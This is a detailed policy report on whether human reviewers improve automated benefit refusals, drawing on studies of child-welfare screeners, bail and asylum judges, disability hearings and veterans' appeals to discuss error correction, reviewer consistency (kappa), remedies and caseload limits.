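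The workers investigated 66% of the families marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the tool had marked by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of the false marks, so d is 0.43. They must have overridden less than 34% of the correct marks, and probably about 29%, because they investigated 71% of all the families whose corrected score called for it. But the corrected score can also be wrong about a family. A worker who overrode a mark that matched it may have learned from the caller that the child was safe, so 0.29 probably overstates f.

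They were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the homes and opened a case for more than half of the families whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others. This is good evidence that the callers' information and the county's records had led the workers to the right families.

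Recruiters and lenders did less well in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict the results. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, while a "fair" one did not. Next, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants, with help from the fair model, the generic model or neither. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

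The professionals followed the two models equally often, but not very often. Even when the grades of two applicants were far apart, they picked the better-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model, and those with a model earned no more than those without. Yet the generic model still influenced them. Without help they slightly favoured women, but with the generic model, which favoured men and Germans, they did too. The researchers interpreted the result as algorithm aversion, and EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that summarised the work for policymakers, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

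### A hundred experiments compared

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The loss was a little larger for choices between fixed options (g = −0.27), which most benefit decisions are.

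The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was more accurate. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment tested the same kind of participants on different tasks, with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. On photographs of birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine.

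These figures put limits on d and f. The AI was wrong about 27% of the birds, but only 10% of the final answers were wrong, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, even if they never spoiled a right answer. On the hotel reviews, errors rose from 27% to 31%, so people must have spoiled at least 5% of the AI's right answers. The table compares these estimates with those from child welfare and recruitment. The recruitment figures assume that the professionals overrode good and bad advice equally often.

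| Task | d | f | Error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming birds | At least 0.63 | At most 0.14 | 12% or less |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Unknown | At least 0.05 | About 30% or more |
| Mandatory child-welfare investigations | 0.43 | About 0.3 | About 40% |
| Choosing job and loan applicants | About 0.45 | About 0.45 | 50% |

At the benefit office, 20% of refusals are wrong. Checking them would help if the reviewers were as good as the people who named birds, but would add errors at any of the other rates. The estimates are rough and count different things as errors, so they don't predict how well the office's reviewers would do, but they make the office's assumed rates look optimistic.

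### What newer studies with language models add

Most of this evidence is older than the wide use of language models in offices, and work from 2025 and 2026 has so far mainly confirmed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, though its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

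If an office's screens let a reviewer uphold a refusal with one click but make her fill in a form to reverse it, the extra effort will probably lead her to reverse fewer wrong refusals.

Language models may also make wrong advice more convincing by explaining it fluently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* cites a 2022 review of about 60 studies, in which Passi and Vorvoreanu found that users tend to adopt AI advice without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* mentions recent work on office tasks in which people with fluent assistance felt that they understood a great deal but learned the least. A rules engine would give the woman's reviewer a code for "income above limit". A language model might write two fluent sentences explaining that her income of £1,950 exceeds the £1,800 limit. That explanation would be true, but it would make anyone reading it less likely to ask where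 the £1,950 came from.

Better models could also make human review less useful. If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, reviewers will make decisions less accurate wherever the model judges the same file better than they do. An office also can't assume that a language model would be a more sceptical reviewer. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether models that audit software for security holes rely too much on a scanning tool's reassurances, and the phrase "asymmetric deference" in its title is part of the answer.

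### When people do add accuracy

The people who improved on the algorithm usually had information it lacked, but that information helped only if they could tell which of it mattered. Angelova and colleagues compared the few judges who beat the algorithm with the rest. Both groups overrode it about equally often, for similar defendants, and used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. They differed in what else they considered. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

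It also helps if the machine's mistake is easy to see. The child-welfare workers could open the county's own records, where a family's history was correct, and compare them with a score calculated from zeros. The tool gave no reasons for its scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether reasons would have helped. Workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the explanation and stopped opening the records. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. To help the woman's reviewer, an explanation would show the payroll entry, with its date, next to the previous three months.

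Expert reviewers are not always better at correcting the machine's mistakes. The bird experiment suggests that expertise helps, and the child-welfare workers had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues left open whether workers hired later would have that skill. Among the bail judges, however, years of experience made no difference. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

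People don't always improve when they see the results of their decisions. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds. A single dramatic case can even make people's decisions worse. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, the less skilled judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in their results. A reviewer would learn more from a count, such as how many of her last 50 reversals a second check confirmed. The recruiters in the Commission's experiment complained that they never got this kind of feedback.

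### Do the remedies work?

The best-supported remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. The woman's reviewer would have to work out the claim herself, which takes longer, and she would still refuse it if she had only the same payroll total. People may also cling to an answer they have committed to, which could raise f, so reducing over-reliance doesn't necessarily improve accuracy.

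An office can go further and hide the software's answer from the reviewer altogether, which gives it two separate decisions to compare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and that a reviewer who doesn't see the software's answers gets one file in ten wrong. She will disagree with the software on 45 wrong decisions and 95 right ones. If her answer always prevailed, she would overturn about twice as many right decisions as wrong ones. If an equally accurate colleague settles the 140 disagreements, the office corrects about 40 wrong decisions and overturns about ten right ones, with 70 more hours of work. This holds only if the software and both reviewers make their mistakes independently, which they would not if they all worked from the same wrong income figure.

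Hiding only the confidence score would probably achieve much less. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that displayed confidence and those that didn't, or between those with and without explanations. A smarter approach is to show advice only when it is likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an experiment in which people predicted whether a defendant would offend, and software then either showed them its own estimate or didn't. One version showed the estimate when it was predicted to be more accurate than the person's, another showed it at random, and others showed it always or never. Comparing these groups can show whether people benefit from seeing less advice in general or only from seeing it in the right cases.

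Managers can also plant files with known errors, as airport security does when it projects images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If the benefit office plants 40 a month and reviewers correct 30 of them, its estimate of d is 0.75, with a 95% range of about 0.6 to 0.9. Six months of this would narrow the range to about 0.7 to 0.8, and the extra files would take reviewers only 20 hours a month. Planted errors should also keep reviewers alert, because wrong decisions become less rare in their queue, and give them feedback that they seldom get from real errors. But nobody planted errors in the studies of judges, child-welfare workers and recruiters, so the size of the effect on benefit reviewers is a guess. Managers can also plant only mistakes they already know about, so the planted files would not have included the bonus problem in the month it first appeared.

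The evidence for making reviewers write a reason for every decision they uphold is indirect. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with a mandatory mark but not to agree with it. Even without such a rule, a recommendation can give cover to the person who follows it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges got recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, which fits the idea that a recommendation makes some decisions less risky for a judge. If reviewers must give reasons only when they overturn a decision, agreeing is easier, and requiring reasons either way would at least remove that imbalance.

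Accountability doesn't reliably make people more careful, though. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which it reduced automation bias. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before they faced re-election, with little change in misconduct. Detention was safer for the judges because voters might blame them for a release that went wrong. A reviewer who writes reasons for a manager worried about overspending might likewise find it safer to refuse. At five minutes a file, writing reasons for 1,000 decisions would also take 83 hours a month, a ninth of the reviewers' time, and a busy reviewer might soon paste the same sentence into every file.

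### From experiments to a benefit office

In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) concluded from experiments like these that organisations should use human overseers only when there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The EDPS (2025) also considers it unlikely that merely including a person will prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because the person has too little control over the system. Applied strictly, Walter's rule would remove reviewers from every office that hasn't run a trial, even where they are useful, so it makes more sense as an argument for running trials.

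Reviewers in an office could do better or worse than the people in laboratory studies. The Commission's researchers deliberately gave their models only the information that the recruiters also saw. This made the comparison fair, but it removed people's main advantage, which is access to information the model lacks. The benefit office's reviewers can ring an employer, and this may let them do much better than the recruiters. On the other hand, the AI in the bird and hotel tasks was wrong 27% of the time, and an office whose software is wrong 5% of the time should expect its reviewers to be less watchful. Participants in online experiments also work briefly for a small bonus, while reviewers do the same work for years, often under time pressure. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks researchers chose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory.

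The evidence from real workplaces is also mixed. Child-welfare workers caught many faulty scores, but bail judges mostly made things worse. This may be because the workers had a caller's account and full records, while the judges had a report and a short video hearing. The comparison can't prove this, because the cases, tools and measures of success all differed.

The experiments are even weaker evidence about review after a complaint. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues compared, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, much as a reviewer would when checking refusals before the letters go out. A reviewer who handles the woman's complaint also hears about the bonus. Suppose reviewers who only reread the file have a d of 0.3 and an f of 0.05. Among the 200 requests in the earlier example, 40 of them about wrong refusals, they would correct 12 refusals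 and overturn eight right ones. If information from the claimants raised d to 0.8 and left f unchanged, they would correct 32.

The gain may not be so large. The reviewer hears only the claimant's side, so she may be too quick to believe a false story. She may also hesitate to contradict a decision her own office has already sent out. In interviews after the Commission's experiment, recruiters and lenders put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. Still, a finding that people rarely catch errors in a file the machine has already read doesn't show that they ignore what a claimant tells them.

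### A trial that could settle the question

The benefit office can't review all 2,000 of its monthly refusals, so it could choose 1,000 by lottery for reviewers to check before the letters go out, and let the other 1,000 take effect without a check. Everyone refused could still ask for a review. Afterwards, assessors who don't know which refusals reviewers had checked would thoroughly re-examine a random sample from each half, including by calling employers, and the office would correct every mistake they found.

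If d is 0.8 and f is 0.05, as assumed, the error rate among reviewed refusals should fall from 20% to 8%, and a sample of 200 from each half would be enough to detect the difference. If d is only 0.6 and f is 0.1, the rate falls only to 16%, and assessors would need to check about 1,400 from each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At an hour a file, this would take all five reviewers nearly four months, so several offices would have to share the work or an outside body would have to pay for it.

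The assessors should count how often reviewers overturn correct refusals as carefully as they count corrections of the machine's mistakes. The bail study could not count such reversals directly because researchers cannot observe what detained defendants would have done if released. A benefit office has less difficulty because it can investigate a refused claim as easily as one it granted.

To test a remedy, the office should randomly assign reviewers, rather than files, to each way of working, because a reviewer who decides some files before seeing the software's answer may carry the habit into her others. Five reviewers are too few for this, which is another reason to involve many offices. The trial should also run for months, because trust in a tool changes with use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends designs for measuring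 that change. It cites a randomised trial of AI-aided colonoscopy in ordinary clinical practice, so such trials are possible where mistakes are serious.

The office can't withhold a review from anyone who complains, but it can randomise the order in which reviewers read the papers. Half could start with the claimant's letter and half with the software's reasons. If those who start with the letter reverse more wrong refusals without reversing more correct ones, the office can change the order for everybody at almost no cost.

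## Do different reviewers reach the same decision?

Even if a trial showed that the benefit office's reviewers correct 80% of wrong refusals, the woman with the bonus would not know her own chances. The office would get that average if each of its five reviewers corrected 80% of errors, or if four corrected 90% and the fifth corrected 40%. In the second case, a wrongly refused claimant whose file goes to the fifth reviewer has less than half the chance of a correction that the others have. She can't choose her reviewer, and she will probably never learn that a different one would have given her a better chance.

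If two women have the same figures on file, a rules engine refuses both, while two reviewers may refuse one and pay the other. The software's consistency isn't worth much when it makes the same mistake about bonuses 60 times a month. Still, a person who asks for a human decision gives up a uniform rule for the judgement of whoever is on duty.

### Where noise comes from

Noise can have several sources. Some reviewers are stricter than their colleagues on every file, which researchers call level noise. Others are stricter only on certain kinds of file, which is pattern noise. The same reviewer may also decide the same file differently on a Monday morning and a Friday afternoon, which is occasion noise. Suppose three reviewers each read the same 200 refusals, half about employees and half about self-employed people.

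| Reviewer | Employees' refusals overturned | Self-employed people's refusals overturned | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 40% |

C's overturn rate is 20 percentage points higher than A's in both groups, so they differ only in level. A and B have the same overall rate, but a self-employed claimant is three times as likely to succeed with A as with B, which a manager who looked only at the totals would miss. To find occasion noise, the office would have to give a reviewer her old files again some months later without telling her.

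### Agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree. Suppose two of the office's reviewers separately read the same 100 refusals.

| | Second reviewer upholds | Second reviewer overturns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer upholds | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First reviewer overturns | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 files, which sounds good. But each upholds 80% of refusals, so they would often agree even if they never opened a file. Two people who each upheld a random 80% would both uphold 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the files and both overturn 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the reviewers cover:

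kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Claimants would probably find it easier to grasp that, in the table, only 10 of the 20 people whose refusals the first reviewer overturned would have succeeded with the second.

Kappa depends on how often reviewers overturn decisions as well as how often they agree. If the same two reviewers had both upheld 40 files, both overturned 40 and split on 20, they would again have agreed on 80%, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. So an office shouldn't compare kappas from two programmes with very different overturn rates. High agreement also doesn't prove that reviewers are any good, because two people who always defer to the machine agree on every file. Kappa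 is undefined in that case, because the formula divides zero by zero.

An office can also use agreement between reviewers to check its assumptions about the detection rate (d) and the false-overturn rate (f). If 20% of refusals are wrong, d is 0.8 and f is 0.05, two reviewers who make their mistakes independently should agree on 86% of refusals, with a kappa of about 0.56. If d is 0.6 and f is 0.1, they should agree on 76%, with a kappa of 0.25. Each reviewer overturns 20% of the files in both cases, so the office can distinguish them by the agreement rate but not by the overturn rate. A kappa of 0.375 would suggest that the reviewers are worse than the office has assumed. If reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree more often and the check will overestimate their accuracy.

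The office would need more than 100 files to measure agreement between reviewers precisely. With 100, a measured kappa of 0.375 could reflect a true value from about 0.1 to 0.6. Reading 400 refusals twice would narrow the range to roughly 0.25 to 0.5 and take 200 extra hours.

### What a lottery can show

An office that assigns files to reviewers at random can learn something about their consistency without having two people review the same file. Random assignment gives each reviewer about the same mix of easy and hard files, and of honest and dishonest claimants. If one reviewer overturns far more refusals than another over several hundred files, the difference must come from the reviewers.

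Some difference between reviewers will arise by chance. A reviewer who reads 300 refusals a month and would overturn 20% in the long run will usually have a monthly rate between about 15% and 25%, so a colleague's rate of 35% is a concern but 23% is not. Comparing rates under the lottery also shows only the minimum disagreement. If one reviewer overturns 10% of refusals and another 40%, they would disagree on at least 30 of every 100 files they both read, and on as many as 50 if they never overturned the same one.

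### Asylum judges and disability judges

American asylum cases are the best-known example. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) covers four levels of the system, including 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Clerks assign cases to officers and judges at random. To make the comparison fairer, the three law professors also looked at applicants from one country at a time.

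In the federal immigration court in Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. If those two judges had decided the same 100 Colombian cases at those rates, they would have disagreed on at least 83. In one regional asylum office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%. The judge's gender and earlier work experience were strongly associated with the outcome, as was the quality of the applicant's lawyer.

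The gaps between asylum judges have lasted. TRAC, a nonprofit research project that collects American court data, compares judges who have each decided at least 100 asylum cases. According to its *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), one San Francisco judge refused 1.3% of applicants between 2019 and 2024 and another refused 91.6%. In New York, judges' refusal rates ranged from 9.5% to 91.6% in 2007 and from 3.2% to 92.6% in the newer data.

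These figures compare judges fairly only if cases are assigned at random, and TRAC notes that the government has assigned more judges to specialised dockets, whose cases differ from their colleagues'. Larger courts, such as San Francisco with 50 judges, also tend to have wider ranges, because a range reflects only the two most extreme judges. But small courts can have wide ranges too. Sacramento had a range of 86 percentage points with 11 judges, while Tucson and El Paso, with five judges each, had ranges of 16 and 66.

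Taylor's *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* described disparities of this kind as déjà vu, because other agencies had produced them before. Disability benefits are the closest comparison to the rent claim. If the Social Security Administration (SSA) refuses a claim twice, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, and SSA policy is to assign these cases in rotation. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) covers 1,062 judges who each closed more than 200 cases in the 2023 financial year. They granted 57% of claims on average, with individual rates from 6% to 95%. In one hearing office, one judge granted 91% and another granted 21%.

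Chance can't explain such gaps. The judge with the 95% rate decided 244 cases in Greensboro, North Carolina, where the office average was 61%. A judge who shared the office's standards would almost always have had a rate between about 55% and 67%.

Inspectors interviewed 27 staff, who mentioned differences in how judges interpret evidence, claimants' access to health care, the amount of medical evidence and the local population. The last three could well explain differences between regions, but they don't explain well why two colleagues who take cases in rotation from the same area would decide differently. The inspectors also stressed that, for most of the outlying judges, the SSA's Appeals Council upheld more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed. But the Council asks whether substantial evidence supports a decision, and a contested medical file may well support either answer. If so, the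 Council could uphold both a strict judge's decisions and a lenient one's, and a claimant's result would still depend on which judge she got.

*Social Security Disability* (2017), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which judge heard it. The estimate held constant the characteristics of claimants, judges and hearing offices that GAO could measure. Social Security Administration officials said the variation wasn't surprising, given the complexity of appeals.

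All these people decide claims themselves, while the office's reviewers check a machine's decisions. The closest evidence on that kind of checking comes from the bail judges described earlier. The judges who improved on the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, so override rates would not have shown which judges did better, just as the totals do not show the difference between A and B.

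### Routing changes the figures

A routing rule can make reviewers look inconsistent without changing anything they do. Suppose two reviewers both read 1,000 refusals, 800 easy and 200 hard.

| Files | Agreement | Refusals each reviewer overturns | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 98% | 2% | 0.49 |
| 200 hard | 60% | 50% | 0.20 |
| All 1,000 | 90% | 12% | 0.53 |

If the office lets the software settle the easy files and sends reviewers only the hard ones, measured agreement falls from 90% to 60% and kappa from 0.53 to 0.20. Kappa for all the files is higher than for either group because part of the reviewers' agreement comes from telling easy files from hard ones. Similarly, a platform that shows moderators only the posts its filter can't classify will appear less consistent than one whose moderators also remove obvious spam. Its moderators may be just as good, but for a larger share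 of the people whose posts they review, the decision depends on which moderator they get.

Overturn rates can't be compared between reviewers who receive different files. For example, three reviewers might each overturn 80% of wrong decisions (d = 0.8) and 5% of correct ones (f = 0.05). The first gets the 500 decisions with the lowest confidence scores, 40% of which are wrong, and overturns 35% of them. The second gets the next 500, where 15% are wrong, and overturns 16%. The third checks the random sample of decisions that nobody else reviews, where 2.5% are wrong, and overturns 7%. A manager who ranked them by overturn rate would wrongly conclude that the first was too ready to overturn decisions and the third too ready to approve them.

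An office could assign some files at random so that it can compare reviewers. If 60 of each reviewer's 300 monthly files were drawn at random from a common pool, the office would have 720 comparable files per reviewer after a year, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points. The other 240 could still go to the reviewers who are best at them. Specialisation may be worth some loss of comparability. Hubert finds, in a theoretical model of courts, that unbiased judges who differ from one another may make more errors when cases are assigned at random than when they can choose their cases.

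### The veterans' appeals experiment

The strongest evidence on a remedy comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges decide veterans' appeals about their benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft opinions for quality review. Full-time staff attorneys read these drafts and, if they found a legal error, wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that the appeals court sent back.

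Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used records of nearly 600,000 cases to test whether reviewing draft decisions worked. A lottery chose which drafts were reviewed, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have differed only in the review. Veterans appealed the two groups of decisions about equally often, and the court sent back about the same share of each. The estimates were precise, so a useful effect would probably have shown up.

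Ho and colleagues concluded that the programme was probably ineffective "by design", because the Board also used it to produce an accuracy rate. A team that looked harder for errors would have lowered the figure the Board reported to Congress. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports that the Board claimed 91% to 95% accuracy for over a decade. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of error, the court returned nearly three-quarters of them. Veterans presumably appeal the weaker decisions, so this isn't the error rate for all decisions, but it is hard to reconcile with 95% accuracy.

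The review was also unlikely to make judges more consistent. The attorneys assessed each draft by itself, and GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) describes a later version in which they flag only "undebatable" errors. If one judge usually believes veterans' accounts of back pain and another usually doesn't, neither is making an undebatable error. Judges could also ignore the memos. The Board has since begun to track how many judges say they will make the correction, but it disagreed with GAO's recommendation to study how consistent judges are, which is still open.

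So the experiment is strong evidence against this programme, but only weak evidence against checking for consistency, because the Board wasn't doing that. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues draw on a pilot that Ames designed when he ran the Board's quality review office. They want courts and outside groups involved as well as managers, which makes sense if managers have a reason to report good figures.

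### Other remedies

The SSA has done more to compare its judges with one another. GAO describes "heat maps" that showed whether a type of error was common among all judges or repeated by one, who then got direct feedback. Since 2011, the tool "How MI Doing?" has let judges compare their figures with those of their office, region and the country. It also shows them why the Appeals Council sent cases back and links to related training.

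The results look moderately good. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* notes that variation between disability judges narrowed from 2007 to 2015, and that the improvement was credited to quality assurance and training. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of judges who granted more than 70% of claims fell by two-thirds, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General. But the SSA never ran a controlled test and hadn't systematically evaluated its reviews, so other changes may explain some of the improvement. Judges' approval rates still ranged from 8.6% to 98.2% in the year to July 2026, according to Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Approval Rates & Judge Statistics*, a vendor's tally of SSA data. The tally includes judges with as few as 50 decisions, which widens the range somewhat.

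Publishing each judge's figures doesn't seem to be enough to make decisions consistent. TRAC has let immigration judges compare their refusal rates since 2006. It reports that disparities appeared to shrink while the courts, urged by the attorney general at the time, made a concerted effort to reduce them. The gains faded, and TRAC suspects this was partly because judges were under pressure to work faster and had less time for training and discussion.

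Adding a second reader reduces disagreement more directly. Suppose two reviewers read every refusal separately and a third decides when they disagree. With a d of 0.8, an f of 0.05 and independent mistakes, two such panels would disagree on about 5% of refusals, while two single reviewers would disagree on about 14%. The panels would also be more accurate, with a d of about 0.9 and an f below 0.01. But they would need 214 readings for every 100 files, so the office could review only about 700 refusals a month instead of 1,500.

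Calibration sessions take less time. All five reviewers decide the same 20 files separately, then meet to discuss where they disagreed. That takes 50 hours of reading plus the meeting, and it exposes pattern noise that a dashboard misses, such as A's and B's opposite views of self-employed income. But the most senior person may win the argument with a wrong answer, and everyone may then repeat the mistake. In peer review, colleagues read one another's finished decisions, and they can easily be too polite to disagree. Reviewers should record their own answers before either exercise, and the office should check afterwards whether agreement has risen on new files.

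The office can also write down what the reviewers settle, as courts do with precedents. A note that a one-off bonus doesn't count as monthly pay would bind all five reviewers. But each precedent is in effect another rule, so it will miss unforeseen cases, and reviewers can read it differently. GAO gives the example of a veterans' judge who misinterprets a court precedent about a disease and so grants more claims than colleagues. Comparing the judges' grant rates for that disease would reveal the misreading, so precedents work better when somebody also measures consistency.

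### The price of individual judgement

The Board of Veterans' Appeals refused on principle to study whether its judges decided consistently. Its officials told GAO that there "will and should be variance" in how judges apply the law to the facts of each case, that judges must be free from pressure, and that forcing consistency would conflict with codes of judicial conduct. According to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), the department that runs the Board had long acknowledged that equally competent adjudicators could often reach different decisions on the same evidence, but it didn't measure how often they did.

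The argument for letting reviewers differ has some force. A right to a human decision is meant to ensure that somebody considers what is unusual about a case, and people who do that honestly will sometimes disagree. If the legal test is whether a claimant had a "reasonable excuse" for missing an appointment, a reviewer who has cared for a sick parent may see an excuse where her colleague doesn't. An office that allowed no such differences might have little reason to use human reviewers instead of writing another rule for the software to apply.

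Ramji-Nogales and colleagues reply that people with similar cases are owed similar treatment. They quote Robert Jackson, a former attorney general, who told Congress in 1940 that it offends justice when a judgement depends largely on a judge's personality. They also value predictability, because people who can foresee the result can settle disputes without a fight. Their reply is strongest against level noise. The Miami judge who granted 5% of Colombian claims hadn't found something unusual in each file that his or her colleague had missed. A difference that large appears whatever the facts are, so it can't result from paying attention to them. The argument from judgement therefore supports a reviewer who can point to something in the claimant's file, but not one who simply refuses more people.

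Measuring variation also doesn't require eliminating it. GAO told the Board that a study could show where judges misunderstand the law and could benefit from training. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend training and better appeals rather than quotas.

Even so, the fear of pressure is reasonable, as the immigration courts have shown. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that the administration removed judges with high grant rates. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 279 judges who were fired or resigned in the 2025 and 2026 financial years, about 38% of the bench. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters refused a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. The dismissals can't be the whole cause of the fall in grant rates, since TRAC (2025) found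 that rates had been falling steadily before the change of president.

By June 2026, judges were refusing 94% of asylum cases. Two judges who each refused a random 94% would agree on 89% of cases without reading any of them, so the courts might look more consistent than ever on a simple count of agreement, even though the judges' kappa would be zero. An office that flags outlying reviewers has to flag those who refuse too much as readily as those who grant too much, or its staff will learn to refuse cases to avoid being flagged.

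### How much variation is acceptable?

It helps to know first how often reviewers disagree with themselves. If a reviewer unknowingly rereads her own files and changes her mind on 6% of them, the office can expect two different reviewers to disagree on at least about 6%, unless it uses panels or gives reviewers more time. If two colleagues disagree on 14%, the other eight percentage points come from differences between people, which the office can try to reduce.

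The office then has to find out whether the splits are mistakes or differences of opinion. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 refusals twice and split on 140. The office could give all 140 to two panels of three experienced people, who ring employers and work without seeing each other's answers. If the panels agree on 120 of the 140, most of the splits had a right answer that one reviewer missed, and the office should treat them as errors. If the panels agree on only about 70, as they would by tossing coins, the law doesn't settle these cases, and better reviewers wouldn't help much. Somebody with the authority, such as a minister or a tribunal, could settle the point for everyone, or say openly that it is for each reviewer to decide.

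At half an hour a reading, the second readings and the panels would take about 920 hours, more than the five reviewers work in a month, and the calls to employers would add to that. Several offices could share the work. Before they see the results, they should set a limit on how often reviewers may disagree, as they would for the software's error rate, and it should be lower where more is at stake. Disagreement on 5% of claims may be tolerable for travel refunds, but for rent claims it would mean that one household in 20 keeps or loses its help depending on which reviewer handled its claim. Applicants should have a say in whether that is acceptable.

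## Are there enough reviewers, with enough time?

The benefit office's five reviewers have 750 hours a month, which is too few to study their own disagreements properly, and their caseload could also grow. If a new law widened the grounds for review and the office had to send them 2,500 cases a month instead of 1,500, they would need 1,250 hours at 30 minutes per case.

Without more staff, the office can cut the time per case to 18 minutes, let the backlog grow by 1,000 files a month, or send reviewers 1,000 fewer cases.

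Cutting review time to 18 minutes gives every file a reviewer, but that may be too short to ring an employer and wait for an answer. Suppose 400 of the 2,500 decisions are wrong. If reviewers keep to 30 minutes and read a random 1,500 files, with a detection rate (d) of 0.8 and a false-overturn rate (f) of 0.05, they correct 192 decisions and wrongly overturn 63, a net gain of 129. If they read all 2,500 at the faster pace and d drops to 0.5 while f stays the same, they correct 200 and wrongly overturn 105, a net gain of 95. The faster pace is better only if d stays above about 0.59.

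If the office lets the backlog grow instead, 6,000 files will be waiting after six months, and a new file will wait four months. After a year the wait will be eight months, and a tenant may lose her home before her file is reviewed. Sending reviewers fewer cases causes the fewest complaints, because the 1,000 people who miss out on a review don't know they would have had one. If the office drops files at random, 160 wrong decisions a month take effect without review.

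### Why waiting times jump

Queues also form at offices that have enough reviewers on average. Files arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. A quiet hour helps only if there is a backlog to work on, since a reviewer can't save it for a busy day. For a single reviewer, if files arrive at random and review times vary widely (queueing theorists assume an exponential distribution), the average wait before she starts on a file is

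average review time × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of her time that she is busy. With 30-minute reviews, the wait is two hours if she is busy 80% of the time, four and a half hours at 90% and almost 50 hours at 99%. Several reviewers who share a queue keep people waiting for less time, because one long file holds up only one of them, but their waits also climb steeply near full use.

Absences do more damage. The table shows what happens at the benefit office when one of the five reviewers is ill for a month.

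| Files a month | Share of capacity | Backlog when she returns | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 80% | None | None |
| 1,350 | 90% | 150 | 1 month |
| 1,425 | 95% | 225 | 3 months |
| 1,485 | 99% | 285 | 19 months |

If reviewers are busy 99% of the time, one bout of flu would delay claimants for a year and a half, though a manager could see that workload as efficient. The office can keep some of reviewers' time in reserve without leaving anyone idle by giving them work that can wait, such as checking a random sample of past decisions, but that work may then never get done.

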